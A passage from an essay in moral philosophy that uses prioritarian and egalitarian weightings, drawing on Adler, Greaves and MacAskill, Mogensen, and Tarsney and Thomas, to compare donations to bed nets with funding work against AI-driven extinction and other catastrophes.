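| Square root (γ = ½) | 8.28 | 6.55 | rich person's, 1.27 times |
| Logarithm (γ = 1) | 0.69 | 1.10 | poor person's, 1.6 times |
| γ = 2 | 0.00125 | 0.00833 | poor person's, 6.7 times |

A utilitarian who measures death by lost well-being counts the rich person's death as much worse than the poor person's. A mild priority weight narrows the gap, and at a γ of about 0.67 the two deaths are equally bad. Donors who find the first row offensive can count all deaths equally and then add a weight for poverty, as in the calculation of the cap, but that view differs from prioritarianism and needs its own defence.

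The case also shows how much the cap depends on equal losses. If nine-tenths of humanity are like the rich person and one-tenth like the poor one, the average death in an extinction loses 376 units before any weighting, while a death that aid averts loses 160. Aid therefore starts with a factor of 0.43. The factor is 1.5 with the logarithm and 4.3 at γ = 2. It still cannot exceed 10, but moving from utilitarianism to an unlimited weight on the worst-off raises it more than twentyfold.

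Age also makes a large difference. A two-year-old with the same sort of life as the poor person has had 8 units and would reach 240. With the logarithm, this child's death is 4.9 times as bad as the rich adult's, and at γ = 2 it is 97 times as bad. This strengthens the case for bed nets, which mostly save young children. But an extinction would also kill young children, rich and poor, so accounting for age raises the average victim's weight there too.

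### Adler's simulation of rich and poor, young and old

The legal scholar Matthew Adler calculates these values for the United States in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being* (2025), an open-access book on the regulation of deadly risks. He simulates 25 equal groups of Americans, one for each combination of five ages and five income levels. Average incomes run from about $22,000 in the poorest fifth to $135,000 in the richest. Well-being in each year is the logarithm of income, with zero at $1,000, and poorer people die somewhat younger.

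For each group, Adler calculates how much good it does to slightly lower a person's risk of dying this year. He then scales the results so that the value for a 60-year-old in the poorest fifth is 1.

| View | Age 20, poorest fifth | Age 20, richest fifth | Age 60, poorest fifth | Age 60, richest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 2.8 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Prioritarian, γ = 1 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
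| Prioritarian, γ = 2 | 12.2 | 6.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

For the utilitarian, protecting a rich 20-year-old does almost twice as much good as protecting a poor one, because the rich person can expect more and better years. At γ = 1 that advantage disappears, and at γ = 2 it reverses. But the preference for the young grows as γ rises. Within the poorest fifth, the 20-year-old counts for 2.8 times as much as the 60-year-old on the utilitarian view and 12.2 times as much at γ = 2.

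Adler also proves a general result about income for two people of the same age, with the same risks, one of whom has *k* times as much well-being in every year of life. On Atkinson's formula, saving the better-off person has more moral value when γ is below 1, saving the worse-off person has more when γ is above 1, and the two are equal when γ is exactly 1. This is because multiplying someone's well-being by *k*, both if they die and if they survive, multiplies the moral value of saving them by k^(1−γ). In the earlier example with zero well-being at $400 a year, a person on $80,000 had 7.6 times the well-being of a person on $800. If two such people are the same age and face the same risks, the rich person's death is 7.6 times worse at γ = 0 and 2.8 times worse at γ = ½, while the poor person's death is 7.6 times worse at γ = 2.

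This result applies to people whose advantages last all their lives. If two people have fared equally well so far, prioritarianism favours saving the one with better prospects, however much extra weight it gives the worst-off. Past hardship strengthens a person's claim to be saved, but a bleak future weakens it because they have less to gain from surviving. Some people who want to help the poor will find this hard to accept, which gives them a reason to consider giving extra weight to poverty directly.

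A donor can apply the simulation to the world's poor but has to set the zero point for well-being lower, as in the example with $400. Adler's lowest income group has more than 20 times the income of someone on $800 a year, and on his scale, as on Jones's, a year at $800 has negative well-being.

Adler's cost calculations are more directly relevant to extinction. He calculates the most income people should each give up, in equal amounts, for a policy that lowers everyone's risk of death this year by 1 in 100,000. The limit is $50 for utilitarians, and for prioritarians it is $65 at γ = 1 and $94 at γ = 2. It rises because a person who dies now has less lifetime well-being than if they had lived on with slightly less money, so prioritarians give more weight to preventing the death. Reducing extinction risk also protects everyone at once. Giving priority to the worst-off therefore strengthens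 the case for funding AI safety over ordinary consumption, though it may also strengthen the case for funding bed nets over AI safety.

### Catastrophes with survivors

AI could also cause a catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity but not everyone. Jones mentions that AI systems with expert knowledge of biochemistry could invent a virus far deadlier than smallpox. Shulman and Thornley cite forecasts that imply a 7.6 percent chance that, before 2100, an engineered pathogen will cut the world's population by at least a tenth within five years. In a 2008 survey at a conference on global catastrophes, the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people before 2100, and a 2 percent chance that it would cause extinction.

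A collapse of the food supply could kill even more. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate of 5.5 billion expected deaths from famine after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, in which smoke from burning cities would cool the planet and ruin harvests. Some scientists doubt that the cooling would be so severe. Shulman expects fewer deaths, partly because emergency measures might work, but still billions.

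The share of the poor among the dead may then differ from their share of humanity, which would change the cap on priority. If the poor die at three times the rate of other people, they make up a quarter of the victims instead of a tenth, and the cap falls from 10 to 4. A weight of 10 on each poor death then raises the value of aid relative to reducing AI risk by a factor of 3.1 instead of 5.3. If the poor die at half the rate of others, the cap rises to 19.

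The poor could die at higher rates than others, because they have less access to hospitals in a pandemic and can be outbid for food when it runs short. On the other hand, a virus that spreads along air routes might reach remote villages late, and poor countries have young populations, which helps if the disease is worst for the old. Shulman and Thornley assume that everyone's risk of dying is equal. The United Nations reports that Covid-19 hit the poorest regions hardest, but its evidence concerns incomes rather than deaths. Extreme poverty in sub-Saharan Africa rose by two percentage points and returned to its earlier level only in 2025, which shows that a pandemic can do lasting harm to poor people who survive it.

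The more people a catastrophe kills, the smaller the share of them who can be extremely poor. If a famine killed 5.5 billion people, including all 811 million of the extremely poor, they would be about 15 percent of the dead, and giving them extra weight could still improve the standing of aid by a factor of up to 6.8. If a pandemic killed one billion, the extremely poor could in principle make up as much as 81 percent of the dead, and even an unlimited weight would then improve the standing of aid by a factor of only about 1.2.

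The benefits of preventing smaller catastrophes are also easier to estimate, since some have already happened. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. At that cost, spending up to $32 billion a year would be worthwhile if it lowered the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points. Their pandemic measures cost less than this, so they could pay for themselves even if they never prevented an extinction.

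## Whether richer future people count for less

Counting future people can put AI risk well ahead of global health, but those people may be much better off than anyone in extreme poverty today. Giving extra weight to the worst-off could therefore remove much of the advantage that AI work gets from counting them. How much it removes depends on whether the work improves the lives of people who will exist anyway or allows people to exist who otherwise wouldn't.

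### The objection and the replies to it

*The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a 2019 draft by the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill, defends the view that effects on the far future matter most in choosing what to do now. It also considers how priority for the badly off might count against that view. Over the centuries, incomes have grown, lifespans have lengthened and more people have come to live in democracies. If this continues, future people will be far better off than people are now. With a large enough weight on the worst-off, the best actions would be those that most help people in extreme poverty today, because they would be the worst-off.

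Greaves and MacAskill first reply that future people may not be better off. Climate change, misaligned superintelligence or a repressive world regime could leave them worse off than today's poorest, and much longtermist work aims to prevent such futures. For a similar reason, they think maximin applied to outcomes would support their view. They also reply that longtermist work does so much more good in total that only "quite an extreme priority weighting" would put aid to the poor first.

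Two years later, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) discuss priority for the worst-off in one sentence of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They first argue that risk aversion strengthens their case, because the projects they discuss guard against catastrophes. They then add that much the same holds for ex post prioritarianism, which applies the priority weight to the final distributions a choice may produce.

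The analogy between risk aversion and prioritarianism is incomplete. A risk-averse planner gives extra weight to outcomes with low total well-being, such as extinction, whereas a prioritarian gives extra weight to people whose own well-being is low. Extinction prevents future people from existing rather than leaving them badly off. The analogy works better for bad survival, in which many people live and suffer. The analogy also does not address the point that future people may be rich. The paper is now a chapter of *Essays on longtermism* (2025), which Greaves edited with Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad.

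### How strong the weight would have to be

The second reply depends on how far longtermist work outperforms bed nets before any weighting. In the 2019 draft, Greaves and MacAskill consider a donor with $10,000 to give. They assume that at least a quadrillion people (10¹⁵) are still to come in expectation. A 1 percent chance that civilization lasts another billion years, with 10 billion people per century, is enough to give that number. They also suppose that $1 billion of well-chosen grants would lower the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 0.001 percentage points. On these figures, giving $10,000 to AI work does as much good as saving 100,000 lives. The same amount spent on nets saves about three lives at GiveWell's 2019 estimate of $3,500 per life, so AI work does 35,000 times as much good.

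These inputs are illustrations, and the advantage comes entirely from future people. If we count only the 8 billion people alive now, the same $1 billion saves 80,000 lives at $12,500 each, about three times the cost of saving a life with the Congo nets.

Another example in the draft has a much smaller margin. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a world government forms in the next century, and that $1 billion of grants would raise the well-being of an average life under it by 0.1 percent, with a 0.1 percent chance that the effect lasts until civilization ends. The donor's $10,000 is then worth 100 lives, 35 times as much as the nets.

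In the 2021 version, Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe this century at 0.1 percent or more, and estimate that $1 billion would prevent at least 1 percent of such catastrophes. Each $100 then does as much good as saving a trillion lives if 10²⁴ beings are still to come, a million lives if 10¹⁸ are, and 100 lives if 10¹⁴ are. Spending $100 on bed nets saves 0.025 lives.

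To test these margins, suppose that future people are R times as well off as the people who receive the nets, and that longtermist work only makes small improvements to their lives. On Atkinson's formula, each unit of well-being they gain counts for 1/R^γ as much as a unit for the poor. Priority cancels a margin of M when R^γ equals M, or when

γ = log M / log R.

| Example | Margin over bed nets | γ needed if future people are 10 times as well off | γ needed if they are 100 times as well off |
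|---|---|---|---|
| World government (2019) | 35 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| AI, 10¹⁴ future beings (2021) | 4,000 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| AI, 10¹⁵ future people (2019) | 35,000 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| AI, 10¹⁸ future beings (2021) | 40 million | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| AI, 10²⁴ future beings (2021) | 40 trillion | 13.6 | 6.8 |

A γ of 2.3 is hard to dismiss as extreme, because it is only a little higher than the 1.9 or so that a prioritarian needs to choose the city for the sick child in Parfit's version of Nagel's case. But it means preferring one unit of well-being for a poor person to more than 35,000 units for people 100 times as well off, and many who would choose the city would hesitate at that. An ordinary γ is enough to put the nets first if the margin is 35, but no γ that anyone is likely to accept would do so if the margin is 40 trillion.

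Nets can also do more good than AI work without any priority weight. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that AI work would save only 0.001 lives per $100 if 10¹⁴ people are to come, the chance of catastrophe is 0.001 percent, and $1 billion removes 0.001 percent of that risk. They consider this combination unreasonable but acknowledge that the issue is contentious. Their own estimate also dates from a time when the only major foundation focused on AI risk spent less than $30 million a year on it, so AI work's advantage over nets may be smaller now.

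The last column of the table may also exaggerate how much better off future people could be. On the earlier logarithmic scale, which sets zero well-being at $400 a year, a person living on $80,000 has only 7.6 times the well-being of a person living on $800. Having 100 times as much would require consuming about $5 × 10³² a year. Money alone could not raise well-being that far, though longer and healthier lives might.

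The choice of zero matters a great deal. If it were $790 instead of $400, a person on $2,800 would be 100 times as well off as a person on $800. Adler and Treich point out that on Atkinson's formula the priority weight grows without limit as someone approaches zero, whatever the value of γ. A donor can therefore make the future count for almost nothing by placing zero just below the income of today's poor. The donor should have an independent reason for placing it there.

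The test also makes two simplifications that partly offset each other. First, it treats a future life as equal to a life that a net saves. If future lives contain 10 or 100 times as much well-being, the utilitarian margin grows by the same factor, and every γ in the table rises by 1. Second, it leaves out how little well-being a young child has had so far. The two-year-old in the earlier example would have 8 units in a short life and 240 in a full one, and much of that gain comes at very low levels, where the priority weight is highest. If future people have 24,000 units, correcting for this alone lowers the γ needed in the 35,000 case from 2.3 to 1.7. Making both corrections brings it back to about 2.3.

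### Discounting when descendants may be poor

Economists make a similar adjustment for future wealth when they discount future goods. The standard formula is the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + η × growth.

Here r is the yearly discount rate on consumption, and growth is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person. The term ρ (rho) discounts well-being merely because it comes later. If η is 1.5, growth is 2 percent and ρ is zero, the discount rate is 3 percent. After a century of this growth, people are about seven times richer, and an extra dollar does about a twentieth as much good as it does today.

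Adler and Treich reject any positive ρ. They hold that two outcomes are equally good if they contain the same levels of well-being and differ only in who has which level, and discounting later people's well-being violates that rule. Greaves and MacAskill's argument also depends on ρ being close to zero. At 1 percent a year, everything after the next hundred years would count for less than those hundred years, even if the future were endless. In a survey they cite, 38 percent of economists who specialize in discounting favoured a rate at or near zero.

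The economist Nicholas Stern defended a small discount for a different reason, to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. Adler and Treich object that this treats the risk as fixed, although policy may change it. A funder of AI safety has particular reason to agree, because the funder is trying to reduce that risk.

When people become better off over time, a prioritarian discounts future consumption more than the Ramsey rule does. Atkinson's formula adds γ times the growth rate of well-being to the discount rate. If well-being is logarithmic in consumption, with zero at $400, and consumption grows by 2 percent a year, the well-being of a person on $800 grows by 2.9 percent a year. A γ of 1 then adds 2.9 percentage points to the discount rate for that person, but only 0.4 points for a person on $80,000. The extra discounting makes it harder to justify asking today's poor to go without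 so that richer descendants can have more. Adler and Treich note that as γ rises, the best policy comes closer to equal well-being across generations, even when investment earns a positive return.

However, the rule as written assumes that growth reaches everyone. Greaves and MacAskill compare their first reply with an argument by Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber (2015), who deny that expected growth justifies a high discount rate. Some descendants may be poor, and an extra dollar would help them so much that this possibility can lower the rate or even make it negative.

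Even a small chance that future people will be much poorer than us can sharply lower the discount rate. Suppose again that η is 1.5 and that people will probably be seven times richer in a century, but with a 1 percent chance that they will be ten times poorer than now. The average value of an extra dollar to them is then about 37 percent of its value today, which implies a discount rate of 1 percent a year instead of 3 percent. If the chance is 5 percent, a future dollar is worth 1.6 times as much as a present one, and the rate is about −0.5 percent. Expected consumption is still nearly seven times today's level, so an analyst who looks only at average growth will miss the effect.

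Priority has the same effect on units of well-being. At γ = 2, a unit for someone 100 times as well off as today's poor counts one ten-thousandth as much as a unit for the poor. But if there is a 1 percent chance that this person will instead have only a tenth of the well-being of today's poor, the expected weight is about the same as the weight on today's poor, so a small risk of a terrible future can cancel the whole discount for a probable rich one.

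This helps a particular project only if the project's benefits reach people in the bad future. A grant that makes a prosperous society somewhat more prosperous has no effect in a future of poverty, so its benefits should get the full discount. The higher weight applies to grants that prevent the bad future or help people cope with it, so Greaves and MacAskill's first reply is strongest for work against bad survival.

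The alternative use of the money also matters, as it does for spending on AI safety. If η is 1, a dollar does eight times as much good for future people on $10,000 a year as for taxpayers on $80,000, but giving it to someone on $800 a year does 12.5 times as much good as giving it to those future people.

### Making lives better and adding lives

The discount for future wealth applies in full only to small improvements in lives that would go well anyway. Better institutions under a world government and slightly faster economic growth would both bring such improvements. Preventing extinction also lets people exist who otherwise never would, and the formula for a fixed population cannot be used to value that.

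Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes an extension called total prioritarianism. It adds up g(w) for everyone who ever lives and sets g(0) at zero, so that a life with zero well-being adds nothing. A group of N people who all have well-being u then adds

N × g(u).

If g is the square root, a life of 240 units adds 15.5 to the total and a life of 24,000 units adds 155. This prioritarian therefore counts the richer life as 10 times as valuable, while a utilitarian counts it as 100 times as valuable. On both views, twice as many such lives add twice as much value.

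Saving the two-year-old adds g(240) − g(8), which is less than g(240), while a new life of 240 units or more adds at least g(240). So however sharply g bends, a new life at least as good as the saved child's full life counts for more than saving the child. If AI work allows 35,000 such people to live for every child the nets save, giving priority to the worst-off cannot rank the nets above AI work.

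Under total prioritarianism, a rich person who doesn't exist yet can count for more than a dying child. This is because the whole of a new life counts as a gain, whereas the child has already had part of theirs. The view gives no special favour to the rich, but this result may seem to get priority backwards, and some people will take it as a reason to reject the view.

Much the same is true of bad survival. Suppose a misaligned AI would leave someone with 8 units of well-being or less, and safety work would give that person more than 240. This gain covers the child's entire range and more, so it counts for more than saving the child on any version of g. The objection that future people will be rich is therefore strongest against projects that make a good future slightly better. In Greaves and MacAskill's example of such a project, the margin over bed nets was only 35.

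### Functions that can value a new life

Total prioritarianism needs a function g that is finite at zero well-being, but Atkinson's formula has no finite value there when γ is 1 or more. At γ = 2, g(w) is −1/w, which is negative for every life worth living and falls without limit as well-being approaches zero. Taken literally, this implies that adding a happy person makes the world worse and that it would be better if nobody else were born. Adding a constant to the formula doesn't help, because no constant can raise an infinitely negative value to zero.

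At γ = 1, where g is the logarithm, a new life counts as good if its well-being is above 1 and bad if it is below 1. Whether someone's existence is good would then depend on the unit we use to measure well-being, so a donor cannot apply the table's γ of 2.3 directly to lives that AI work would add.

Atkinson's formula does equal zero at zero well-being when γ is below 1, but then it has trouble with lives that are worse than nothing. The square root of a negative number, for example, is not a real number. Adler and Treich mention a negative exponential function as an alternative. If we add a constant to make it zero at zero, it becomes

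g(w) = 1 − e^(−kw),

where a higher k means stronger priority. This function covers good and bad lives alike, and no single life can add more than 1. At k = 0.01, a life of 240 units adds 0.91, a life of 24,000 adds almost exactly 1, and saving the two-year-old adds 0.83. The rich future life has nearly lost its advantage over the saved child, but 35,000 such lives still outweigh one child by a wide margin.

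The exponential has a drawback too. Multiplying everyone's well-being by 10 can change its ranking of outcomes, even though people's relative well-being stays the same. Adler and Treich prefer Atkinson's formula because its rankings don't change. A prioritarian who wants a γ above 1 and also wants to value new lives therefore has to give something up or add a further principle.

### Critical levels and people who may never exist

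One such principle sets a critical level c above zero, which a new life must exceed to make the world better. A new person then adds g(w) − g(c), which is finite even when γ is above 1 because the formula no longer uses g(0).

At γ = 2, with a critical level of 50, a new life of 24,000 units adds about 0.02 and saving the two-year-old adds 0.12. The new life counts for a sixth as much as saving the child, so the margin of 35,000 falls to about 5,800. Cancelling the margin completely would require a critical level of about 22,000, more than 90 percent of the future people's well-being. The result would then be due mostly to the high critical level, rather than to the extra weight for the worst-off. A critical level of 50 also has an unwelcome implication for the poor, because adding a person with 40 units of well-being makes the world worse even though that person's life is worth living.

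Person-affecting views go further, holding roughly that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Greaves and MacAskill explain that if humanity dies out, there is no one for whom the absence of later generations is worse. The deaths of people alive now still matter, but the value of N new lives no longer counts. A prioritarian who holds such a view would therefore weigh AI deaths against malaria deaths among present people only.

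Prioritarians disagree about whether to accept this. Nils Holtug holds that coming into existence can benefit a person, so concern for how people fare can extend to possible people. Campbell Brown argued in 2007 that the simplest form of prioritarianism fails once populations can vary, and proposed several revisions. In 2017 Jake Nebel outlined a person-affecting prioritarianism for choices in which different possible people might exist. A donor who wants to give priority to the worst-off has to choose among these approaches, because that priority doesn't settle how much creating someone is worth.

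Future people can still matter a great deal on a person-affecting view. Greaves and MacAskill describe futures in which an AI system, or a dictator who uses one, controls a large civilization for as long as it lasts. Safety work might change how well people live in such a future without greatly changing how many people there are. On "wide" person-affecting views, these futures can be compared by matching people in one with people in the other, even if they are different individuals. On "narrow" views, the futures can't be compared, which Greaves and MacAskill consider implausible. A wide view therefore still supports preventing futures in which humanity survives but people live badly, even if failing to create good lives is no loss.

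### Why bad lives count for more

Giving priority to the worst-off also affects whether continued survival is good. Because g is concave and equals zero at zero, a life below zero takes away more value than a life equally far above zero adds. Mogensen, who credits this point to Holtug, notes that it supports a weak form of the procreation asymmetry, on which the reason against creating a miserable life is stronger than the reason for creating a happy one.

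With the exponential function at k = 0.01, a life of +100 adds 0.63 and a life of −100 subtracts 1.72, or 2.7 times as much. Suppose every future life has one of these two levels. A utilitarian would prefer survival to extinction if fewer than half of the lives were bad, but a prioritarian using this function would prefer it only if fewer than about 27 percent were. If 30 percent were bad, a utilitarian donor would have reason to prevent extinction, while the prioritarian would regard a longer future of that kind as a loss.

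Mogensen concludes that prioritarianism supports a more pessimistic view of the future than total utilitarianism does. But the same asymmetry strengthens the case for preventing terrible futures. Giving a future person a life of +100 instead of −100 is worth twice as much as adding a life of +100 for a utilitarian, and 3.7 times as much for this prioritarian. It is worth 0.86 times as much as saving the two-year-old without priority for the worst-off, and 2.8 times as much with it. A donor who accepts this view has a reason to favour work to prevent futures in which people survive but have bad lives over work that only prevents extinction, and more reason than a utilitarian to put such work ahead of bed nets.

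## Whether human extinction would be bad for equality

Egalitarians care about how well off people are compared with one another, and if nobody else is ever born, no new person can be worse off than anyone else. Some philosophers have therefore asked whether human extinction would be good in one respect, even if terrible overall. How much this weakens the case for work on AI risk depends on how we add up inequality across a population and how much weight we give equality relative to well-being.

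### The levelling-down objection

Suppose that half of a population can see and half are blind. Blinding the sighted would make everyone equal without helping anybody. If inequality is bad in itself, this change would be in one way an improvement, which many people find absurd. Parfit (1997) calls this the levelling-down objection in *Equality and Priority*.

Most egalitarians value well-being as well as equality, so they agree that blinding people for the sake of equality would be bad on balance. The levelling-down objection is that doing so would not be good in any way, so egalitarians can't answer it just by saying that blinding people would be wrong. Some reply that only overall verdicts matter, but Parfit (2012) rejects this defence because a moral theory can also be wrong about which facts make an outcome better or worse.

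In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin accepts that levelling down is good in one respect. He treats equality as one ideal among several, and thinks undeserved inequality is bad because it is unfair. He traces the objection's force to what he calls the Slogan, the strict person-affecting view that a situation can't be worse in any way unless it is worse for someone. One reason to doubt the Slogan comes from policies that change who is born. If the people born have worse lives than the different people who would otherwise have lived, many of us think the outcome is worse, even though it may be worse for nobody. Temkin also argues that the Slogan conflicts with the idea that people should fare in proportion to what they deserve.

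Like other person-affecting views, the Slogan makes it hard to count the absence of future generations as a loss. A donor who funds AI safety mainly for the sake of those generations therefore needs a reason other than the Slogan to reject egalitarianism. Parfit thought there was one, because what egalitarianism implies about the blindness case seems implausible whether or not we accept the Slogan.

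The objection doesn't apply to prioritarians, because they consider only how well off each person is in absolute terms. Blinding the sighted makes some people worse off and nobody better off, so prioritarians see nothing good in it. Temkin reports an argument by Ingmar Persson that the idea behind the Slogan still counts against prioritarianism. If a gain of 10 units counts for more when it goes to someone badly off, the extra moral value isn't an extra benefit to anyone.

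Parfit also describes "deontic" egalitarians, who object to inequality only when it involves wrongdoing and so have no reason to welcome levelling down or extinction. But their view may give less support for helping the global poor. Parfit imagines a world in which nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic, with half of humanity at 100 and half at 200. A deontic egalitarian can't say that this inequality makes the world worse than one with everyone at 145, because nobody caused the gap. Some versions also apply only among members of the same community. A donor who thinks global inequality is bad whatever its cause needs the stronger belief that it is bad in itself, which raises the problem about extinction.

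### Equality among the people who would die

Extinction would not make the people who die in it equal, even though it looks like an extreme case of levelling down. Egalitarians often compare well-being over whole lifetimes, and some people who die together can have had much better lives than others.

In the earlier example, the rich 40-year-old has had 400 units of well-being so far and the poor 20-year-old has had 80. If both live on, they will reach 800 and 240. If both die now, the gap between them is 320 instead of 560, but the rich person has had five times as much well-being as the poor one, instead of 3.3 times.

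Extinction also increases inequality between old and young. If an old person has already had 240 units and a two-year-old with 8 units would also reach 240, killing both leaves a gap of 232 where there would have been none. So any strong egalitarian case for extinction has to rest on the people who would never be born. (Everyone might face the same risk of dying, but equality of risk is a separate matter.)

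### The argument against further births

Mogensen examines an argument that, as far as equality is concerned, it would be best if nobody else were born. Its premises are that inequality is bad in itself and that there will be many more inequalities if people continue to be born. Mogensen applies this to inequalities in lifetime well-being between people, wherever and whenever they live.

The argument needs an additive measure of inequality, such as the sum of the gaps between every pair of people. Adding a person never reduces that sum, and increases it unless the newcomer is as well off as everybody else. An averaging measure, however, can fall as the population grows. The Gini coefficient, for example, divides the sum of the gaps by the square of the population size and by average well-being. It is zero when everyone is equal and approaches 1 when one person in a large population has everything.

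Mogensen uses an example from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius to show the difference. One population has one person at 10 and one at 20. The other has one person at 10 and 999 at 20.

| Measure | One at 10, one at 20 | One at 10, 999 at 20 | More equal population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of gaps | 10 | 9,990 | the smaller |
| Gini coefficient | about 0.17 | about 0.0005 | the larger |
| Number of equal pairs | 0 | 498,501 | the larger |

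The sum of the gaps rises because the person at 10 is now worse off than 999 people instead of one, but the Gini coefficient falls because nearly everyone is at the same level. People who think the larger population is more equal have a reason to prefer an averaging measure, while those who sympathize with the one person who is worse off may prefer the sum.

Temkin's work offers an objection to the Gini coefficient. He compares two people with well-being levels of 10 and 20 to two people at 1,000 and 2,000, and holds that the second pair is more unequal because the gap is 100 times as large. The Gini coefficient is the same for both pairs. If AI made everyone's life 100 times as good, the Gini coefficient would not change, while the sum of the gaps would grow a hundredfold. An egalitarian who agrees with Temkin can still avoid the argument against births by using the average gap, which divides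 the sum by the number of pairs but not by average well-being.

Averaging doesn't guarantee that survival is better for equality, either. Suppose that all 100 billion people who have lived so far had one unit of well-being each, and that everyone born from now on will have 100. Extinction now would leave a Gini coefficient of zero. The coefficient would be 0.82 if 10 billion more people lived first, and 0.49 if 100 billion more did. If 10¹⁵ more people lived, it would be only about 0.0001, because nearly everyone who ever lived would be equally well off. So on this measure, a short period of high well-being is much worse for equality than a very long one.

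The argument also assumes that equality has no positive value. Arrhenius calls this view negative egalitarianism and contrasts it with positive egalitarianism, which holds that each equal pair of people makes the outcome better. The larger population in his example has 998 more unequal pairs than the smaller one, but also 498,501 equal pairs. If we subtract the gap in each unequal pair and add a credit for each equal pair, a credit of just over 0.02 units is enough to put the larger population ahead. In real life hardly any two people have exactly the same well-being, so positive egalitarians would have to give credit for near-equality too. Whether survival counts as good or bad for equality could then depend on how close two people's well-being must be to earn that credit.

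Mogensen mentions another solution, which he finds in Parfit's work. We could count the inequality between two people against an outcome only if both of them also exist in the alternative. Inequalities involving someone who would otherwise never have lived would then give no reason to prevent that person's birth.

Despite these replies, Mogensen thinks both assumptions of the argument are credible if egalitarianism is. He also considers the objection that the argument ignores animals. He finds it hard to believe that inequality between humans and animals matters morally, but if it does, including it probably strengthens the egalitarian case for human extinction, because humans can have much better lives than animals can.

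### How much weight equality would need

Even if extinction is best for equality, it may still be a great loss overall. Suppose that the value of a population is its total well-being minus λ (lambda) times the sum of all the gaps. With n people and a Gini coefficient of G, that value is

total well-being × (1 − λnG).

Because of the n in the brackets, doubling the population without changing the distribution of well-being doubles total well-being but quadruples the sum of the gaps. Suppose we choose λ so that inequality reduces the value of a population of 8 billion by a tenth. A population of 80 billion with the same Gini coefficient then has no value. If 10¹⁵ people live, the badness of inequality is 12,500 times their total well-being, so extinction would be much better. Even a λ that reduces the value of 8 billion lives by only 0.0008 percent is enough to cancel the value of 10¹⁵ lives.

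Equality therefore needs very little weight to make extinction preferable, if we add up gaps across all of time and keep the weight fixed. But this way of weighing equality has other consequences few egalitarians would accept. Making the best-off person one unit better off adds one unit to every gap between that person and someone else. Once λ times the number of other people exceeds 1, this improvement makes the world worse overall, although nobody has lost anything. Levelling down the best-off would then be good on balance, which pluralist egalitarians deny.

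Tarsney and Thomas (2022), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, describe a view that avoids this. It starts with total well-being and subtracts α (alpha) times the average gap times the population size. As long as α is below ½, making someone better off never makes the world worse. The average gap is twice the Gini coefficient times average well-being, so the value of a population is

total well-being × (1 − 2αG).

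The population size no longer appears in the brackets, and G can't exceed 1 if nobody's life is worse than nothing, so the value is positive for any α below ½. If future people make up nearly the whole population, survival is still good, and doubling the number of people without changing the distribution of well-being doubles the value.

Giving extra weight to the worst-off raises the value of aid relative to AI work, but only modestly. A unit of well-being for the worst-off person counts for 1 + 2α, which is always less than 2, while the value of survival falls to 1 − 2αG times its utilitarian value. The table shows the first figure divided by the second, which is the most that aid could gain.

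| α | Gini coefficient of future well-being | Value of survival that remains | Most that aid could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 94% | 1.3 times |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 85% | 1.8 times |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 70% | 2.1 times |
| just under 0.5 | 0.3 | 70% | 2.9 times |
| just under 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% | 5 times |

A factor of 5 could decide a close comparison between nets and AI work, but it would not overturn a margin of 4,000, the smallest in Greaves and MacAskill's 2021 examples of AI work. Weighting for equality matters more when comparing futures in which humanity survives. With α just under ½, a future with a Gini coefficient of 0.6 is worth only 40 percent as much as an equal one with the same total.

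Mogensen notes that egalitarians such as Temkin readily accept that enough well-being can outweigh inequality, so they need not prefer extinction. Someone who gave preventing injustice absolute priority over well-being might have to conclude that extinction would be better overall, because there will be more injustices if people continue to be born. But philosophers have written almost nothing about how to add up justice and injustice across whole worlds, so it is unclear whether a plausible theory of justice has this result.

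### When other populations are very large

Some egalitarian views leave out population size and rank outcomes by average well-being minus a penalty for inequality. These views can make extinction seem much less important. Tarsney and Thomas imagine 10 billion people at well-being level 1. We can either raise all of them to 2 or create new people at 1.5. On a view based on averages, it is better to help the existing people, however many new people we could create.

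The comparison changes if there is a large background population that our choice doesn't affect. Suppose a million people at level zero exist whatever we do. Adding one person at 10 raises the average by about 0.00001, and adding two raises it by about 0.00002, so each additional person again counts for about the same. Inequality works similarly, because nearly all the gaps between a newcomer and other people are gaps with the background population. The newcomer's effect on inequality therefore depends almost entirely on the newcomer's own level. Tarsney and Thomas prove that several egalitarian views approach a form of prioritarianism as the background population grows.

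Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population is enormous. About 100 billion humans have lived so far, and they conservatively estimate that 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs went extinct. There may also be civilizations on other planets that we can never reach.

The paper illustrates how much this matters using average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average well-being and gives inequality no weight. In its example, 10 billion people are alive now, and there is a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe. If it is avoided, 10¹⁷ more people will live at a well-being level of 2. We can keep the present generation at 1.5, or lower it to 1 to reduce the risk. With no background population, the sacrifice is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least 25 percentage points. With 10¹³ background individuals at an average of zero, a reduction of 1 in 8,000 is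 enough, and with 10²⁰, 1 in 40 million is enough.

The answer therefore depends heavily on who belongs in the background population. If it contains only the 100 billion humans of the past, with an average of 1, the same formula requires a reduction of about 1 in 44. Someone who cares about averages and leaves out animals and aliens will rank extinction risk far lower than a total utilitarian. Tarsney and Thomas reply that the point of such views is to make the whole world better, and that the background would still be very large if simple animals were given less weight.

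Including animals can remove the egalitarian's special reason to help poor people before rich ones. Tarsney and Thomas consider it plausible that the background consists mostly of small animals with well-being close to zero. Nearly every human with a life worth living, rich or poor, would then be better off than almost everyone else. On their view with the weight α, each unit of human well-being above zero would count for about 1 − 2α, whoever received it. If the background also far outnumbers the people of the future, this discount applies equally to the nets and to AI work, so the egalitarian ranks them as a total utilitarian does.

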